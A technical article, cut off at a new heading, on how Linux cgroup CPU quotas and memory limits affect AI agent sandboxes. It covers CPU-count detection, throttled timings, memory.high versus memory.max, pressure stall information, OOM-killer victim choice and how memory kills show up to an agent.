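`nproc` began taking CPU quotas into account in September 2025, as Brady (2025) announced in *coreutils-9.8 released [stable]*. It rounds the quota to the nearest whole number of processors, with a minimum of one, and ignores quotas on version 1 of cgroups, according to Brady's patch *nproc* (2025). Many sandbox images do not have this change yet. Debian 13, for example, ships coreutils 9.7, according to its copy of the coreutils *NEWS* file.

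Go 1.25, released in August 2025, limits the number of threads that run Go code at once to the quota, rounded up. It periodically rechecks the quota in case an operator has changed it. A project gets the new behaviour only if its `go.mod` file names Go 1.25 or later, so an agent that works on an older repository may still get 64 threads. According to a comment in Go's *cgroup linux*, Go reads only the limit on the process's own group and can miss a tighter limit on a parent group. `nproc` does check parent groups, but container runtimes tend to hide those outside the container, and then `nproc` can't find their limits either.

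Java has followed CPU quotas for longer. Red Hat's *Java 17* (2022) shows output with an effective CPU count of 2 for a quota of 200,000 µs and a period of 100,000 µs. Java rounds fractional counts up, and Norrbin kept that behaviour when reorganising the code in *Add os interfaces to get machine and container values separately*.

However, detection can fail without a warning. In a bug report to Red Hat about the login server Keycloak, Java counted one processor on Linux 6.11 and all 16 of the host's on Linux 6.12. OpenJDK's *JDK 8347129* explains that Java looked for the cpuset controller in an old kernel list, did not find it and turned off its container support. Bittencourt describes the same kind of failure with the memory controller.

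Python is an exception among these, and it matters for agents. According to Python's *os* documentation, `os.cpu_count()` returns the number of processors in the system. The newer `os.process_cpu_count()` returns the number the process is allowed to run on, so it follows a cpuset but not a quota. Python's process pools have used the newer function since version 3.13, as Python's *Use os.process_cpu_count()* records, but they still start too many workers under a quota. Lawson (2019) reported the problem in *Way to detect CPU count inside docker container*, after Python counted four CPUs in a container limited to one. The list of changes in Python 3.15 includes no fix. Ruby had the same problem when a developer asked for a change in Ruby's *Make Etc.nprocessors cgroup-aware on Linux*.

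A program can't reliably derive a processor count from a cgroup's CPU weight, because the group's share of processor time depends on the other groups competing for it. Java used to calculate a count this way, and sometimes used fewer processors than it could have. OpenJDK's *JDK 8301759* turned this calculation off by default.

Operators can avoid most of these differences by setting the counts themselves. `PYTHON_CPU_COUNT=2` works from Python 3.13, `GOMAXPROCS=2` works in every version of Go, and `OMP_NUM_THREADS=2` works for `nproc` and many numerical libraries. A virtual machine with two virtual processors doesn't need these settings, because its own kernel reports only two.

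### Slow commands and misleading timings

An agent gets no error message when its command hits a processor limit. The command takes longer but still returns exit code 0, unless something in it depends on timing. A test that allows one second for a reply may fail in the sandbox but pass elsewhere, and the model may then try to fix code that works.

Agents that optimise code for speed have a bigger problem, because they use timings to judge their changes. Suppose a function takes 20 ms and a background build keeps exhausting the sandbox's quota. One measurement may fall entirely within the 25 ms in which the group runs, and another may include a 75 ms pause and give 95 ms. A model that takes one measurement before its change and one after could conclude that the change made the function almost five times faster or slower.

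*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a sandbox's resources affect the time tool calls take. It ran ten tool calls ten times each under three allocations of processors and memory, and compared their times with those recorded at 8 CPUs and 16 GB. With smaller allocations, the calls took longer and their times varied more between runs. Because the experiment reduced processors and memory together, it does not separate their effects.

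The same researchers compared benchmark scores under two policies. Under strict reservation, each sandbox has its full allocation to itself. Under overcommitment, the host admits more sandboxes than it could serve if all were busy, so a sandbox with a limit of eight CPUs may get fewer. Some scores rose under overcommitment and others fell. Because the work was the same under both policies, a higher score is as wrong as a lower one.

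Li and colleagues also measured the error with AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs. They rescored the same final solutions under each policy. Over 32 tasks, overcommitment raised scores by an average of 77%, with a standard deviation of 278%. Under strict reservation, scores from a second run were on average only 1% higher than those from the first, with a standard deviation of 5%. The large spread under overcommitment means that a few extreme tasks may account for much of the 77%, but it also shows that a single score from a crowded host is unreliable. AlgoTune rewards speed relative to a reference program, so contention that mainly slows the reference would make a solution look better than it is.

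Throttling the competing sandboxes did not solve the problem in these tests. Li and colleagues also ran a version of the controller from *AgentCgroup*, which slows some tool calls to protect others. With it, between 52% and 84% of calls stayed within 10% of their reference time, depending on the workload. The original may perform better, because they had to adapt it to their system and could not give each tool call its own cgroup. Their own scheduler, TideSand, delays a tool call until the host has the capacity to run it, and reduced the average AlgoTune error to −4%.

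Strict reservation is simpler but wastes processor capacity. In one set of runs, it left the host's processors 77% idle on average for six hours. An agent that only fixes bugs rarely needs such precise timings. When an agent does need them, CPU time is often a better measure than elapsed time, because a paused thread doesn't accumulate any. Other sandboxes can still affect CPU time by competing for memory bandwidth, even when every sandbox has its own processors. Li and colleagues found no good ready-made way to divide that bandwidth between sandboxes.

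## Memory: what is counted and how use is held down

A group that has used up its processor quota can wait for the next period, but waiting does not free memory. A sandbox at 99% of its memory limit may be working normally or may be about to have a process killed, depending on how much of its memory the kernel can reclaim.

### What counts toward the limit

The kernel allocates memory in pages, usually 4 KiB each. When a process takes up a new page, the kernel adds it to the memory total of the process's cgroup and every cgroup above it. Kernel developers call this charging.

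The memory total includes programs' working data, such as Python objects, which the kernel calls anonymous memory because no file on disk has a copy of it. The page cache also counts in full, so a command that only reads and writes files still adds to the total. According to Heo's specification, the kernel also counts its own data structures and TCP connection buffers. These structures include records of file names and properties, which add up when an agent installs a package with tens of thousands of small files.

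Files in a tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its files in memory, count toward the sandbox's memory limit, so a 600 MiB file takes up 600 MiB of it. This is easy to overlook because they look like files on a disk to a program. `/dev/shm` is normally a tmpfs, and some sandboxes mount `/tmp` as one for speed. According to the Linux kernel documentation, these files live entirely in the page cache and, optionally, on swap. The kernel can't drop a file from a tmpfs, because no other copy exists, and the file stays after the process that wrote it exits. Memory that several processes share, which databases and some Python programs use, behaves much the same way.

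The kernel charges each page of memory to the group that first used it, and the charge stays there until the kernel frees the page. Suppose two sandboxes share a read-only dataset of 1 GiB. The one that reads it first is charged for all of it, and the other reads it from the cache without being charged. If the kernel later drops those pages, whichever sandbox reads them next is charged. Heo expects the charge for shared memory to end up, over time, in a group that has enough room for it. In the meantime, the same test suite can appear to use 1 GiB more in one run than in another.

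### From the first page to the hard cap

The kernel charges a page of memory to a group when a program first writes to it, not when the program reserves it. Suppose a group has `memory.high` set to 3.5 GiB and `memory.max` set to 4 GiB. Below 3.5 GiB, the kernel charges each new page and the program continues. The page cache also grows freely, because the kernel normally has no reason to drop cached files while there is room.

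Above 3.5 GiB, the kernel still allocates the page, but the process has to help reclaim memory before it returns to its own code. Reclaim favours file data that no process has used recently. The kernel can drop unmodified pages at once but has to write modified ones to disk first. If the group may use swap, the kernel can also move anonymous memory and tmpfs files there. When reclaim brings the group back to 3.5 GiB, the process continues after a short delay.

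If reclaim doesn't free enough memory, the kernel puts the process to sleep. Chris Down proposed this delay in a 2019 Linux kernel patch, after finding that groups without swap could grow past `memory.high` until the whole machine ran out of memory. Down's test program allocated one megabyte at a time with `memory.high` at 100 MB and almost no swap. Below the limit, each megabyte took about a millisecond. With the patch, the 101st took 0.08 seconds, the 105th took 1.5 seconds, and each one from the 118th on took about 16 seconds. The version that entered the kernel, *mm, memcg*, has the same maximum delay.

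The kernel applies the delay to each small batch of pages, and Down's test had eight batches per megabyte. If *r* is the excess as a fraction of `memory.high`, the delay per batch is about 64*r*² seconds, up to a maximum of two seconds. A group that is 1% over waits 6 milliseconds per batch, and one that is 10% over waits 0.64 seconds. By this formula, a single process with no reclaimable memory would need about half an hour to grow from 3.5 GiB to 4 GiB. The time depends on the kernel's batch size and the memory page size, but a run throttled this way can easily appear to hang.

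Once the group reaches 4 GiB, the kernel has to free memory before it can charge another page. If reclaim fails repeatedly, the group is out of memory. The kernel then runs the OOM killer, because a program writing to a variable isn't making a call that could return an error. A few kinds of allocation never trigger the OOM killer. When one of these fails, the system call that needs the memory may fail with `ENOMEM`, and the kernel skips optional work such as reading ahead in a file.

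Lowering `memory.max` on a running group can have the same result. The kernel sets the new limit first, then reclaims memory and kills processes until the group fits. Before shrinking an idle sandbox, an agent program should therefore check how much of the sandbox's memory the kernel can reclaim.

### A full sandbox that is working normally

In an example sandbox with a `memory.max` of 4 GiB (4,096 MiB), no `memory.high` limit and no swap, the shell and the agent program use 200 MiB of anonymous memory.

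A command from the model installs a large dependency. The installer reads a 500 MiB archive and unpacks it into 2,000 MiB of files. All 2,500 MiB stay in the page cache, and the kernel's records of the new files and other kernel data take another 100 MiB. `memory.current`, the file that shows the group's total, now reads 2,800 MiB, although the installer has exited. A script then writes 600 MiB of test data to `/dev/shm`, which brings the total to 3,400 MiB.

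Next, pytest starts four workers, which grow to 300 MiB each. Together with what is already there, this would make 4,600 MiB, about 500 MiB more than the cap allows. The kernel drops some 510 MiB of cached files as the workers grow. The archive is a good candidate, since no program needs it any more. The tests run at nearly full speed, and `memory.current` settles at 4,090 MiB:

| What the memory holds | Where `memory.stat` shows it | Amount | Can the kernel reclaim it? |
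|---|---|---|---|
| Data of the workers, shell and agent program | `anon` | 1,400 MiB | Only by moving it to swap |
| Cached files from disk | `file` minus `shmem` | 1,990 MiB | Yes, after writing any changes to disk |
| Test data in `/dev/shm` | `shmem` | 600 MiB | Only by moving it to swap |
| Records of files and directories | `slab_reclaimable` | 60 MiB | Mostly |
| Other kernel memory | Rest of `kernel` | 40 MiB | No |

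The gauge is at 99.9% of the cap, but only 2,040 MiB has to stay in memory. The workers could grow by roughly another 2 GiB before the sandbox ran out of memory. They would slow down somewhat earlier, because the cached files include the Python libraries the tests are using. If the kernel drops those, it soon has to read them from disk again.

The 600 MiB of test data would have been much less of a problem in an ordinary directory on disk, where the kernel could have written it out and dropped it from memory. If the model deletes the files from `/dev/shm` after the tests, the group's memory use falls by 600 MiB immediately, but ending the script that wrote them would free none of it.

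### How swap changes the outcome

If the workers grow to 1,000 MiB each, the memory that has to stay comes to 4,840 MiB, which is 744 MiB over the group's cap even with no cached files. With no swap, the OOM killer runs. If the host has swap space and `memory.swap.max` is 1 GiB, the kernel can move 744 MiB to swap and all four workers survive.

`memory.swap.max` is separate from `memory.max`, so this sandbox can hold up to 4 GiB in RAM and another 1 GiB in swap. In version 1 of cgroups, operators instead limited the sum of the two. By default, a version 2 group can use all of the host's swap. An operator who wants a run to fail quickly has to set `memory.swap.max` to zero. Otherwise, a program with a memory leak can spend a long time filling swap before it fails.

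How much swapping slows a run depends on what the kernel moves. The run hardly slows down if the kernel moves test data that the workers have finished reading, but if each worker keeps going through all of its data, the kernel has to read pages back from the disk repeatedly. Heo also warns that code can keep its memory out of swap by touching it in a tight loop, so an operator can't count on swapping out an untrusted sandbox.

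One good time to swap out a sandbox's memory is while it waits for the model, and Li and colleagues do this in TideSand. When the host's memory is more than 90% full, TideSand selects waiting sandboxes, starting with those that have the most resident memory, and instructs the kernel to reclaim 80% of that memory. When the model's reply contains a tool call, TideSand holds the reply back while the kernel reads the swapped pages in again, so that the command doesn't have to wait for them. In a test with AlgoTune, this method on its own gave only slightly better results than plain overcommitment, perhaps because those tasks mainly compete for processors.

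An operator can request the same kind of reclaim by writing an amount, such as `1G`, to a group's `memory.reclaim` file. The kernel may free more or less than that.

### Reading the gauges

`memory.current` shows only how close the group is to its cap. A long session that reads many files will normally push it to the cap and keep it there. `memory.peak` records the highest total so far and has the same weakness. In the example, it would make the sandbox appear to need all 4 GiB, although the tests could have run in much less.

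The peak is more useful for measuring a single tool call. Writing anything to `memory.peak` resets it to the current total, but only for later reads through the same open file. An agent program can keep the file open, reset it before each call and read it afterwards. The result still includes the page cache left by earlier calls.

`memory.stat` gives the breakdown in the table above. Its `file` entry includes tmpfs, so it is 2,590 MiB in the example. Treating all of that as droppable cache overestimates the spare memory by 600 MiB. `file_dirty` shows how much cached data hasn't been written to disk yet, which can be a lot just after unpacking a large archive. `workingset_refault_file` counts file pages that the kernel dropped from the cache and had to load again. If it rises quickly during a test run, the cache has become too small for the files in use.

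High counts in `memory.events` don't necessarily indicate a problem. `max` goes up whenever the group is about to exceed its cap, even if reclaim then makes room, as it often does. The example would produce many `max` events without losing a process. The `high` counter also normally rises in any group whose memory use is held down by `memory.high`.

A direct measure of trouble is the time that programs lose. The kernel publishes it as pressure stall information (PSI), the share of time in which tasks had to wait for CPU, memory or disk. The figures for the whole machine are in `/proc/pressure`, and each cgroup has its own files, such as `memory.pressure`. Heo's usage notes still describe a measure of memory pressure as missing, but the same document now lists this file. It contains two lines:

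```
some avg10=30.00 avg60=12.50 avg300=2.80 total=9000000
full avg10=4.00 avg60=1.50 avg300=0.32 total=1000000
```

*PSI* (Weiner, 2018) defines `some` as the share of time in which at least one task was stalled, and `full` as the share in which all non-idle tasks were stalled at once. The three averages are percentages over the last 10, 60 and 300 seconds. In these invented figures, at least one task was waiting for memory during about three of the last ten seconds, and for about 0.4 seconds no task could do any work. The averages over longer periods are much lower, so the trouble started recently.

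`total` is the accumulated stall time in microseconds. An agent program can read it before and after a tool call. If it rises by 18 million during a 60-second test run, at least one task was stalled for lack of memory during 18 of those seconds, and a timing from that run would be unreliable.

`memory.pressure` is a better file to watch than `memory.current`. The full sandbox in the example would show almost no pressure. If the workers grew until only 50 MiB of cached files remained, `memory.current` would still read about 4,090 MiB, but the pressure would rise as the kernel kept reloading libraries.

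A supervising program can write `some 150000 1000000` to the memory pressure file, and the kernel will wake it when tasks have been stalled for 150 ms within one second, so it doesn't need to keep checking the file. The time window can be from half a second to ten seconds, but programs without special privileges have to use a multiple of two seconds. The warning may still come too late if memory use jumps suddenly. Zheng and colleagues saw an agent's memory use change by as much as 2.9 GB within one second, enough to hit a hard cap before a supervisor has reacted.

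### Protecting the agent program's memory

A large test run can slow down the agent program if both run in the same group. Zheng and colleagues point out that when the kernel reclaims memory, it cannot distinguish the agent program's memory from that of the tools it starts. The kernel can then drop the agent program's cached code or swap out its data, so the program responds late even though its own memory use hasn't changed.

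An operator can use `memory.low` to protect the agent program's memory. This involves splitting the 4 GiB sandbox into two child groups, one for the agent program, with a `memory.low` of 300 MiB, and one for the commands. When the sandbox as a whole reaches 4 GiB, the kernel reclaims memory from the commands. It leaves the agent program's group alone while that group uses less than 300 MiB, unless there is nothing to reclaim elsewhere. Above 300 MiB, the group comes under reclaim pressure in proportion to the excess.

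This protects the agent program from the commands it runs, but not necessarily from other sandboxes. When the whole host runs short of memory, reclaim starts higher in the cgroup tree, and the agent program's 300 MiB are protected only to the extent that the sandbox's own cgroup is.

`memory.min` works the same way, except that the kernel never reclaims the memory it protects. If only protected memory is left, the OOM killer runs. Kubernetes' *KEP-2570* (2021) warns against giving a container a `memory.min` equal to its `memory.max`, because the kernel may then be unable to drop even old cached files and may kill a process while gigabytes of cache remain. The unpacked archive in the example could cause this. `memory.low` is safer for most sandboxes.

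### Slowing down or failing

Heo's specification describes `memory.high` as the main way to control memory use, with `memory.max` as a fallback for buggy or malicious programs. Heo argues that nobody knows in advance how much memory a program needs. Setting `memory.max` too low kills processes, so most operators set it too high and waste memory. Setting `memory.high` too low only slows the program down, and the operator can then correct the setting.

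This depends on somebody noticing the slowdown. In the Linux kernel discussion of Down's patch, Weiner said their team sets `memory.high` and runs a program that watches the pressure files and kills something when the pressure gets too high. Such a program can act earlier than the kernel's OOM killer. The OOM killer may not run at all while the kernel keeps dropping and reloading cached files, because each reclaim technically succeeds. Michal Hocko, another kernel developer, agreed with the purpose but asked how long the kernel should hold up a process if no supervisor intervenes. He argued that the process should eventually run out of memory.

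Kernel developers discussed this again in 2020. Long (2020), in *memcg*, quotes an exchange in which Peter Zijlstra called the two-second maximum delay a failure because a program can still grow without end. Down replied that the maximum leaves an application time to act, and that two seconds per batch had been enough in every case Down had seen. A sandbox that also sets `memory.max` doesn't have to depend on either view, because that limit stops any growth the delays let through.

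Kubernetes ran into the opposite problem when it planned to enable `memory.high` more widely in release 1.28. It withdrew the change because processes in its tests stayed at the limit indefinitely, using up memory as fast as the kernel reclaimed it. They never reached `memory.max`, where the OOM killer would have ended them. Kubernetes attributes this to kernels before 5.9. The later fix ensures that a process makes progress, but at 16 seconds per megabyte an agent might not be able to tell a slow process from a stuck one. Since release 1.37, Kubernetes leaves `memory.high` unset unless the operator asks for it.

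*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) ran batches of recorded agent sessions on a virtual machine with 8 GiB of memory. It tested its own configuration of *AgentCgroup*, which set `memory.high` to 400 MB for tasks it classed as light. The limit slowed tasks so much that a batch of data-analysis tasks took 293.4 minutes. With no memory control, the same batch finished almost seven times as fast, in 43.4 minutes, even though out-of-memory kills and timeouts forced many tasks to start again.

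The 400 MB threshold was low for work that loads datasets, so the result is stronger evidence against a badly chosen fixed limit than against `memory.high` in general. Zhang and colleagues also tried higher thresholds, but these let memory peaks coincide, and tasks ran out of memory again. They attribute the stalls to constant swapping, although they had turned swap off for the sandboxes. Much of the disk traffic was probably program code and data files that the kernel dropped and reloaded. Zheng and colleagues' own preliminary test of *AgentCgroup* was more favourable, with a 29% cut in the 95th-percentile latency of high-priority work when several sandboxes competed for memory.

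An agent program can be the supervisor that `memory.high` needs, since it already watches each tool call for a timeout. It could set `memory.high` to 3.5 GiB and `memory.max` to 4 GiB, and register a trigger on `memory.pressure`. When the trigger fires, it can raise `memory.high` if the host has memory to spare, or end the command and tell the model that memory ran short. If it later lowers `memory.high`, it should open the file with `O_NONBLOCK`; otherwise the agent program itself has to carry out the reclaim.

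Without such a supervisor, it is usually better to set only `memory.max` for a sandbox, leave `memory.high` at its default, and allow little or no swap. A test suite that needs too much memory then tends to fail within seconds, and the model can try again with fewer workers. With a low `memory.high`, the same suite could run until the timeout, and the model would probably look for an endless loop.

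## What happens when memory runs out

When a test suite needs more memory than its sandbox has, the kernel may refuse the request for memory, which can lead to an error message, or it may kill a process. That process may be a test process or the agent program.

### Refused requests and killed processes

A program normally gets an out-of-memory error only when it tries to reserve memory, and in a sandbox the usual cause is an address-space limit. By default, the kernel also rejects any single request larger than the machine's RAM and swap together, but it doesn't compare the request with the cgroup's `memory.max`. On a host with 64 GiB of RAM, a script in a 4 GiB sandbox can reserve 20 GiB for an array without an error. The script reaches the 4 GiB limit later, while filling the array, and the kernel then has to kill a process.

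When a cgroup reaches its memory cap and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, it kills processes only in that group and the groups below it, so other sandboxes on the host keep running.

The host can also run out of memory if many sandboxes peak at once. Its kernel may then kill almost any process on the host, including those in sandboxes well below their own limits. If a sandbox is a virtual machine, its own kernel handles a shortage inside it and kills only processes in that sandbox.

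The `vm.panic_on_oom` setting controls whether the kernel kills a process when memory runs out or panics, which stops the whole machine. At the default of 0, it kills a process. At 1, it panics only when the machine as a whole runs out of memory. At 2, it also panics when a single cgroup runs out, so one leaking test script could stop every sandbox on the host.

### How the kernel picks a victim

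The kernel tries to kill the process that uses the most memory, so that one kill is enough, as van Riel and Rientjes explain in *linux/mm/oom_kill.c*, the source file of the OOM killer. It gives each candidate a score and kills the one with the highest:

score = resident memory + memory in swap + page tables + (`oom_score_adj` × allowed memory ÷ 1,000)

Page tables are the kernel's records of where a process's memory is. The allowed memory is the cgroup's cap plus any swap the group may use. If the whole machine has run out of memory, the allowed memory is all of the machine's RAM and swap.

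The last term, `oom_score_adj`, lets an operator favour some processes over others. Each process has its own value, from −1000 to 1000, in a file under `/proc`. The value is normally zero, and child processes inherit it. Under a cap of 4,096 MiB without swap, each point is worth about 4.1 MiB, so the kernel scores a process with a value of 500 as if it used 2,048 MiB more memory than it does. A value of −1000 exempts the process from the OOM killer, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*.

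A process's out-of-memory score doesn't depend on how long the process has been running or whether it made the request that failed. Memory that several processes share counts in full toward each one's score. A file in `/dev/shm` that no process has mapped doesn't count toward any score, although it takes up part of the cgroup's memory. If a script leaves 3 GiB of files there, the kernel may kill one process after another without recovering any of those 3 GiB.

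Before 2010, the score the kernel used to choose which process to kill was based on address space. The patch that changed this, the Linux kernel's *oom*, mentions desktop systems on which the kernel killed KDE or GNOME instead of the program that was using up the memory. Under the old rule, the kernel would have been likely to kill an agent program running on Node.js, since Node.js reserves far more address space than it uses.

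The kernel sends SIGKILL to the chosen process, the victim, and to any others that share its address space. It also lets the victim use reserve memory so that it can exit. If the victim takes more than two seconds to exit, a kernel thread called the OOM reaper starts to free its memory. Until then, the kernel normally doesn't pick a second victim.

Programs can't catch SIGKILL, so the killed process can't save results or clean up. For example, a killed `git` command can leave `.git/index.lock` behind, and later commands that change the repository's index will fail until somebody deletes that file.

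### Two cases under a 4,096 MiB cap

Suppose the agent program runs inside the sandbox and uses 656 MiB. A test process has grown to 3,200 MiB, and smaller processes and kernel data take up the other 240 MiB. There is no swap, and every `oom_score_adj` is zero. The test process has by far the highest score, so the kernel kills it, and the group's memory use falls to 896 MiB. The agent program keeps running and can report to the model that the command failed.

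In the second case, the model runs `pytest -n 16` and each worker grows to 215 MiB. The workers use 3,440 MiB and the agent program uses 656 MiB, for a total of 4,096 MiB, ignoring the small processes. Together the workers use 84% of the memory, but the kernel compares individual processes, so it kills the agent program, which is three times as large as any worker.

The workers survive, but nothing is left to read their results, and each can grow by another 41 MiB before the kernel has to kill another process. But if the agent program was the first process in its container, the whole container ends. The OOM killer spares the first process on the host, but it can kill the first process in a container.

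A smaller agent program is less likely to be the largest process when memory runs out, and so less likely to be killed. Zheng and colleagues measured a baseline of about 185 MB for Claude Code and its container. At that size, the agent program would be the largest process only if more than 20 equally sized workers filled the memory cap.

The operator can change the outcome with `oom_score_adj`. In the second case, −108 would be enough to move the agent program below the workers. Setting a negative value usually takes root's powers, however, and the commands inherit it unless the agent program raises it for them. It is easier to raise the value for the commands, which any process may do:

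```
choom -n 1000 -- bash -c "pytest -n 16"
```

This adds the full 4,096 MiB to the score of bash and everything it starts, so the kernel kills the agent program last. But if the whole host runs out of memory, the kernel also kills these commands among the first, before other sandboxes' commands that have no adjustment. The code can lower its own value, though usually not below the starting value, so the adjustment guards against accidents but not hostile code.

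Exempting the agent program completely from the out-of-memory killer is risky. If the program leaks memory, the kernel kills everything else in the sandbox and then has nothing left to kill, and the program can get stuck retrying the same memory access. If the whole machine runs out of memory and nothing can be killed, the kernel panics.

A separate cap for the commands works better. If the agent program is in one child group and the commands are in another with a `memory.max` of 3,300 MiB, the workers reach that cap at about 206 MiB each, and the kernel chooses only among them when it kills a process. Without the cap on the commands' group, the sandbox would reach its own limit first, and the kernel could choose the agent program again. Running the agent program outside the sandbox also protects it when the kernel kills a process inside.

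### Killing the whole group

Killing one process can leave the rest of a program useless. A test runner may wait forever for a dead worker, or a server may lose its database. If a cgroup's `memory.oom.group` is set to 1 (the default is 0), the kernel still picks a victim by score, but then kills every process in that cgroup and the cgroups below it. It spares only processes with an `oom_score_adj` of −1000.

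This setting is usually better for a group that contains a single tool call. The kernel kills the shell, pytest and all 16 workers together, so the command fails immediately instead of leaving the agent program waiting. If all tool calls share a group, the kernel also kills a background web server running in it.

When the agent program is in the group too, it is killed even if it is small and has done nothing unusual. In the first case above, one oversized test process would get the agent program killed as well. Zheng and colleagues list three drawbacks of killing and restarting an agent. Starting the container and the agent program took 31–48% of total task time in their measurements, the kill destroys the conversation held in the agent program's memory, and a new run may take a different path to a solution.

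They also write that this context cannot be checkpointed, but that isn't true of all agent programs. A program that saves the conversation outside the sandbox after each step can continue from the last saved step, though it loses running servers and unsaved data.

### Current defaults in Kubernetes and systemd

Kubernetes turns on group kills by default with version 2 of cgroups, so all the processes in a container die together when it runs out of memory. The setting that controls this, `singleProcessOOMKill`, defaults to false, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)* (2026). The company Preferred Networks traces this behaviour to release 1.28. It first patched its own copy of Kubernetes to avoid group kills, then got a setting for them into the official version.

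The number of processes the Linux kernel kills when memory runs out has already surprised users. 2i2c, an organisation that hosts Jupyter notebooks for research communities, describes a case in *Fixing out-of-memory behaviour in recent Kubernetes deployments* (2026). Jupyter runs a notebook's code in a separate process from its server, much as an agent program runs commands in separate processes. When a notebook used too much memory, the kernel used to kill only that process, and Jupyter restarted it. After an upgrade, the kernel killed every process in the user's pod, the Kubernetes unit that holds one or more containers.

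2i2c's engineers found no likely cause in the Kubernetes release notes. The upgrade had also brought a new machine image, which switched the hosts from cgroups v1 to v2 and so activated the group kills. The engineers set `singleProcessOOMKill` to true to restore the old behaviour. A participant in the Kubernetes mailing-list thread *cgroup v1 deprecation* reports that group kills also caused many problems in the project's own automated tests.

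Only someone who can configure the machine can change this setting, and it applies to every container on it. A user without that access can instead run the agent program and its commands in separate containers of the same pod, because Kubernetes turns on the group kill for each container, not for the whole pod.

systemd has a setting called `OOMPolicy=` for each service, with three values:

- `continue` logs the kill and leaves the other processes running.
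- `stop`, the usual default, makes systemd shut down the rest of the service after the kernel has killed one process.
- `kill` sets `memory.oom.group` to 1, so the kernel kills everything at once.

`OOMPolicy` defaults to `continue` for services that manage their own branch of the cgroup tree, but not for ordinary services. If an agent program runs as an ordinary service with its commands in the same cgroup, it can shut down because one test worker ran out of memory. Setting `OOMPolicy=continue` prevents this.

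### Killers that act on pressure

systemd-oomd, a service that comes with systemd, can act before the kernel's OOM killer does. It regularly checks memory pressure and kills a whole cgroup if the pressure stays too high, as systemd's manual explains. It can also act when both RAM and swap are nearly full, which catches a slow leak into swap.

systemd-oomd watches only the parts of the cgroup tree for which the operator has enabled it. According to systemd, it can then kill groups below the monitored one, but only those that have no children or have `memory.oom.group` set. If each tool call has its own group, systemd-oomd can end one command and leave the rest of the sandbox alone. If the agent program and its commands share a group, it kills them together.

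The systemd-oomd defaults are slow for agent work. Memory pressure has to stay above 60% for 30 seconds before it acts, according to systemd's *oomd.conf(5)*, while the memory bursts that Zheng and colleagues measured lasted one or two seconds. Operators can reduce the wait to one second, but the pressure figure is itself a ten-second average. A sandbox therefore still needs a hard cap to stop sudden jumps, but systemd-oomd has plenty of time to act when a test suite is short of memory for several minutes.

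Version 261 of systemd adds rules that let operators choose whether systemd-oomd kills everything in the service, the group with the highest recent reclaim rate, or the group that uses the most swap.

### What reaches the agent

Bash reports a SIGKILL as exit code 137 (128 + 9) and often prints "Killed". But when an agent program runs `bash -c` with a single command, bash often replaces itself with that command instead of starting a child. Python's `subprocess` module then reports the signal itself, as −9, and Node.js reports the signal `SIGKILL` with no exit code. An agent program that checks only for 137 would miss the kill in both cases.

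If the kernel kills a process further down, the model may get a different exit code or none at all:

| Process killed | What the agent program or the model usually sees |
|---|---|
| A script started by bash | "Killed" and exit code 137 |
| A pytest-xdist worker | A message that a worker crashed during a named test; exit code 1 |
| A compiler started by `make` | "Killed signal terminated program cc1plus"; exit code 2 |
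| A worker in Python's `multiprocessing.Pool` | Often nothing, until a timeout ends the script |
| A shell that stays open between tool calls | A closed connection; the working directory and variables are lost |
| The agent program | Nothing reaches the model; the software outside the sandbox sees 137 or a lost connection |

The pytest message can lead the model to blame the wrong test. If 16 workers use about the same amount of memory, the kernel kills whichever uses slightly more, and the test that worker was running may need hardly any. The model may then edit that test, run the suite again and see a different one fail.

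Running out of memory is harder to recognise when the kernel kills a worker process in a pool. Python's `multiprocessing.Pool` starts a replacement but doesn't repeat the lost work, so the script can hang waiting for the missing result until the agent program stops it and reports a timeout. The model may then try to make the code faster when it should reduce memory use.

The same confusion can occur in the software that runs the sandbox. GitLab's *Kubernetes executor pods hanging when OOMKilled with cgroup v2 enabled* describes test jobs whose pods the kernel killed for using too much memory. GitLab's job runner didn't detect the kills, so each job hung and kept its place on the cluster until its timeout. No AI agent was involved, but software that starts agent sandboxes on Kubernetes also has to detect such kills.

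Some programs reach a limit of their own before the kernel's. Node.js sets a maximum size for its JavaScript heap, and a program that exceeds it prints "JavaScript heap out of memory" and aborts, usually with exit code 134, which is easier to diagnose than a kill by the kernel. Some older versions of Node.js derive this limit from the host's memory instead of the sandbox's. The heap may then grow past the sandbox's cap, and the kernel kills the process without a message. Kubernetes' *About cgroup v2* recommends setting the heap size on these versions with `--max-old-space-size`. The problem affects agent programs that run on Node.js as well as the code they work on.

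### Telling a memory kill from a timeout

Exit code 137 shows only that something sent SIGKILL. It could have been the kernel's OOM killer, systemd-oomd, the hard limit on CPU seconds or the agent program's own timer. The `oom_kill` counter in the cgroup's `memory.events` file can distinguish the first cause from the others, because it counts only processes in the group that the kernel's OOM killer has killed, whether the group or the whole machine ran out of memory.

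An agent program can read the file that holds the kernel's OOM-kill counter before and after each tool call. The kernel's OOM killer raises the counter just before it sends SIGKILL, so the program doesn't have to wait for the count to update. systemd-oomd and timers send an ordinary SIGKILL, which leaves the counter unchanged.

The neighbouring counter, `oom`, helps to locate the shortage. It rises when a group reaches its own limit and an allocation is about to fail:

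| Change in `oom_kill` | Change in `oom` | Likely cause of a SIGKILL |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The group, or one below it, reached its cap |
| Rises | None | A group further up, or the whole machine, ran out of memory |
| None | None | A timeout, a CPU limit, systemd-oomd or another program |

An operator who watches only `oom` can miss kills. When Kubernetes gives a pod and its container the same memory limit, the kernel records the `oom` event for the pod, and only `oom_kill` rises in the container's own file. The patch *cgroup2* made a container-monitoring library watch `oom_kill` instead of `oom` for this reason.

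The counter is worth checking after every command, whatever the exit code. If pytest returns 1 and `oom_kill` has risen, the kernel killed a process during the run, which may be why the test failed. If `oom_kill` has risen and the command timed out, the command may have been waiting for a dead worker. A killed background server would also raise the counter, so the agent program can be sure which command lost a process only if each tool call has its own cgroup.

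The counts in a cgroup's `memory.events` file include events from the cgroups nested under it, so the sandbox's file still counts a tool call's events after the agent program deletes that call's cgroup. When the out-of-memory killer kills a whole cgroup, `oom_kill` increases by one for each process killed, and `oom_group_kill` increases by one in total.

The root cgroup has no `memory.events`, so a virtual machine without cgroup limits inside has to be checked through `oom_kill` in `/proc/vmstat`, which counts kills across the whole machine. The kernel log, if readable, gives more detail. Kills at a cgroup's cap appear as "Memory cgroup out of memory: Killed process", followed by the process ID, name and memory use. When the whole machine has run out, the line starts with "Out of memory". An earlier line containing "invoked oom-killer" names the process whose memory request failed, which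 may not be the one that was killed.

### Memory kills in agent runs

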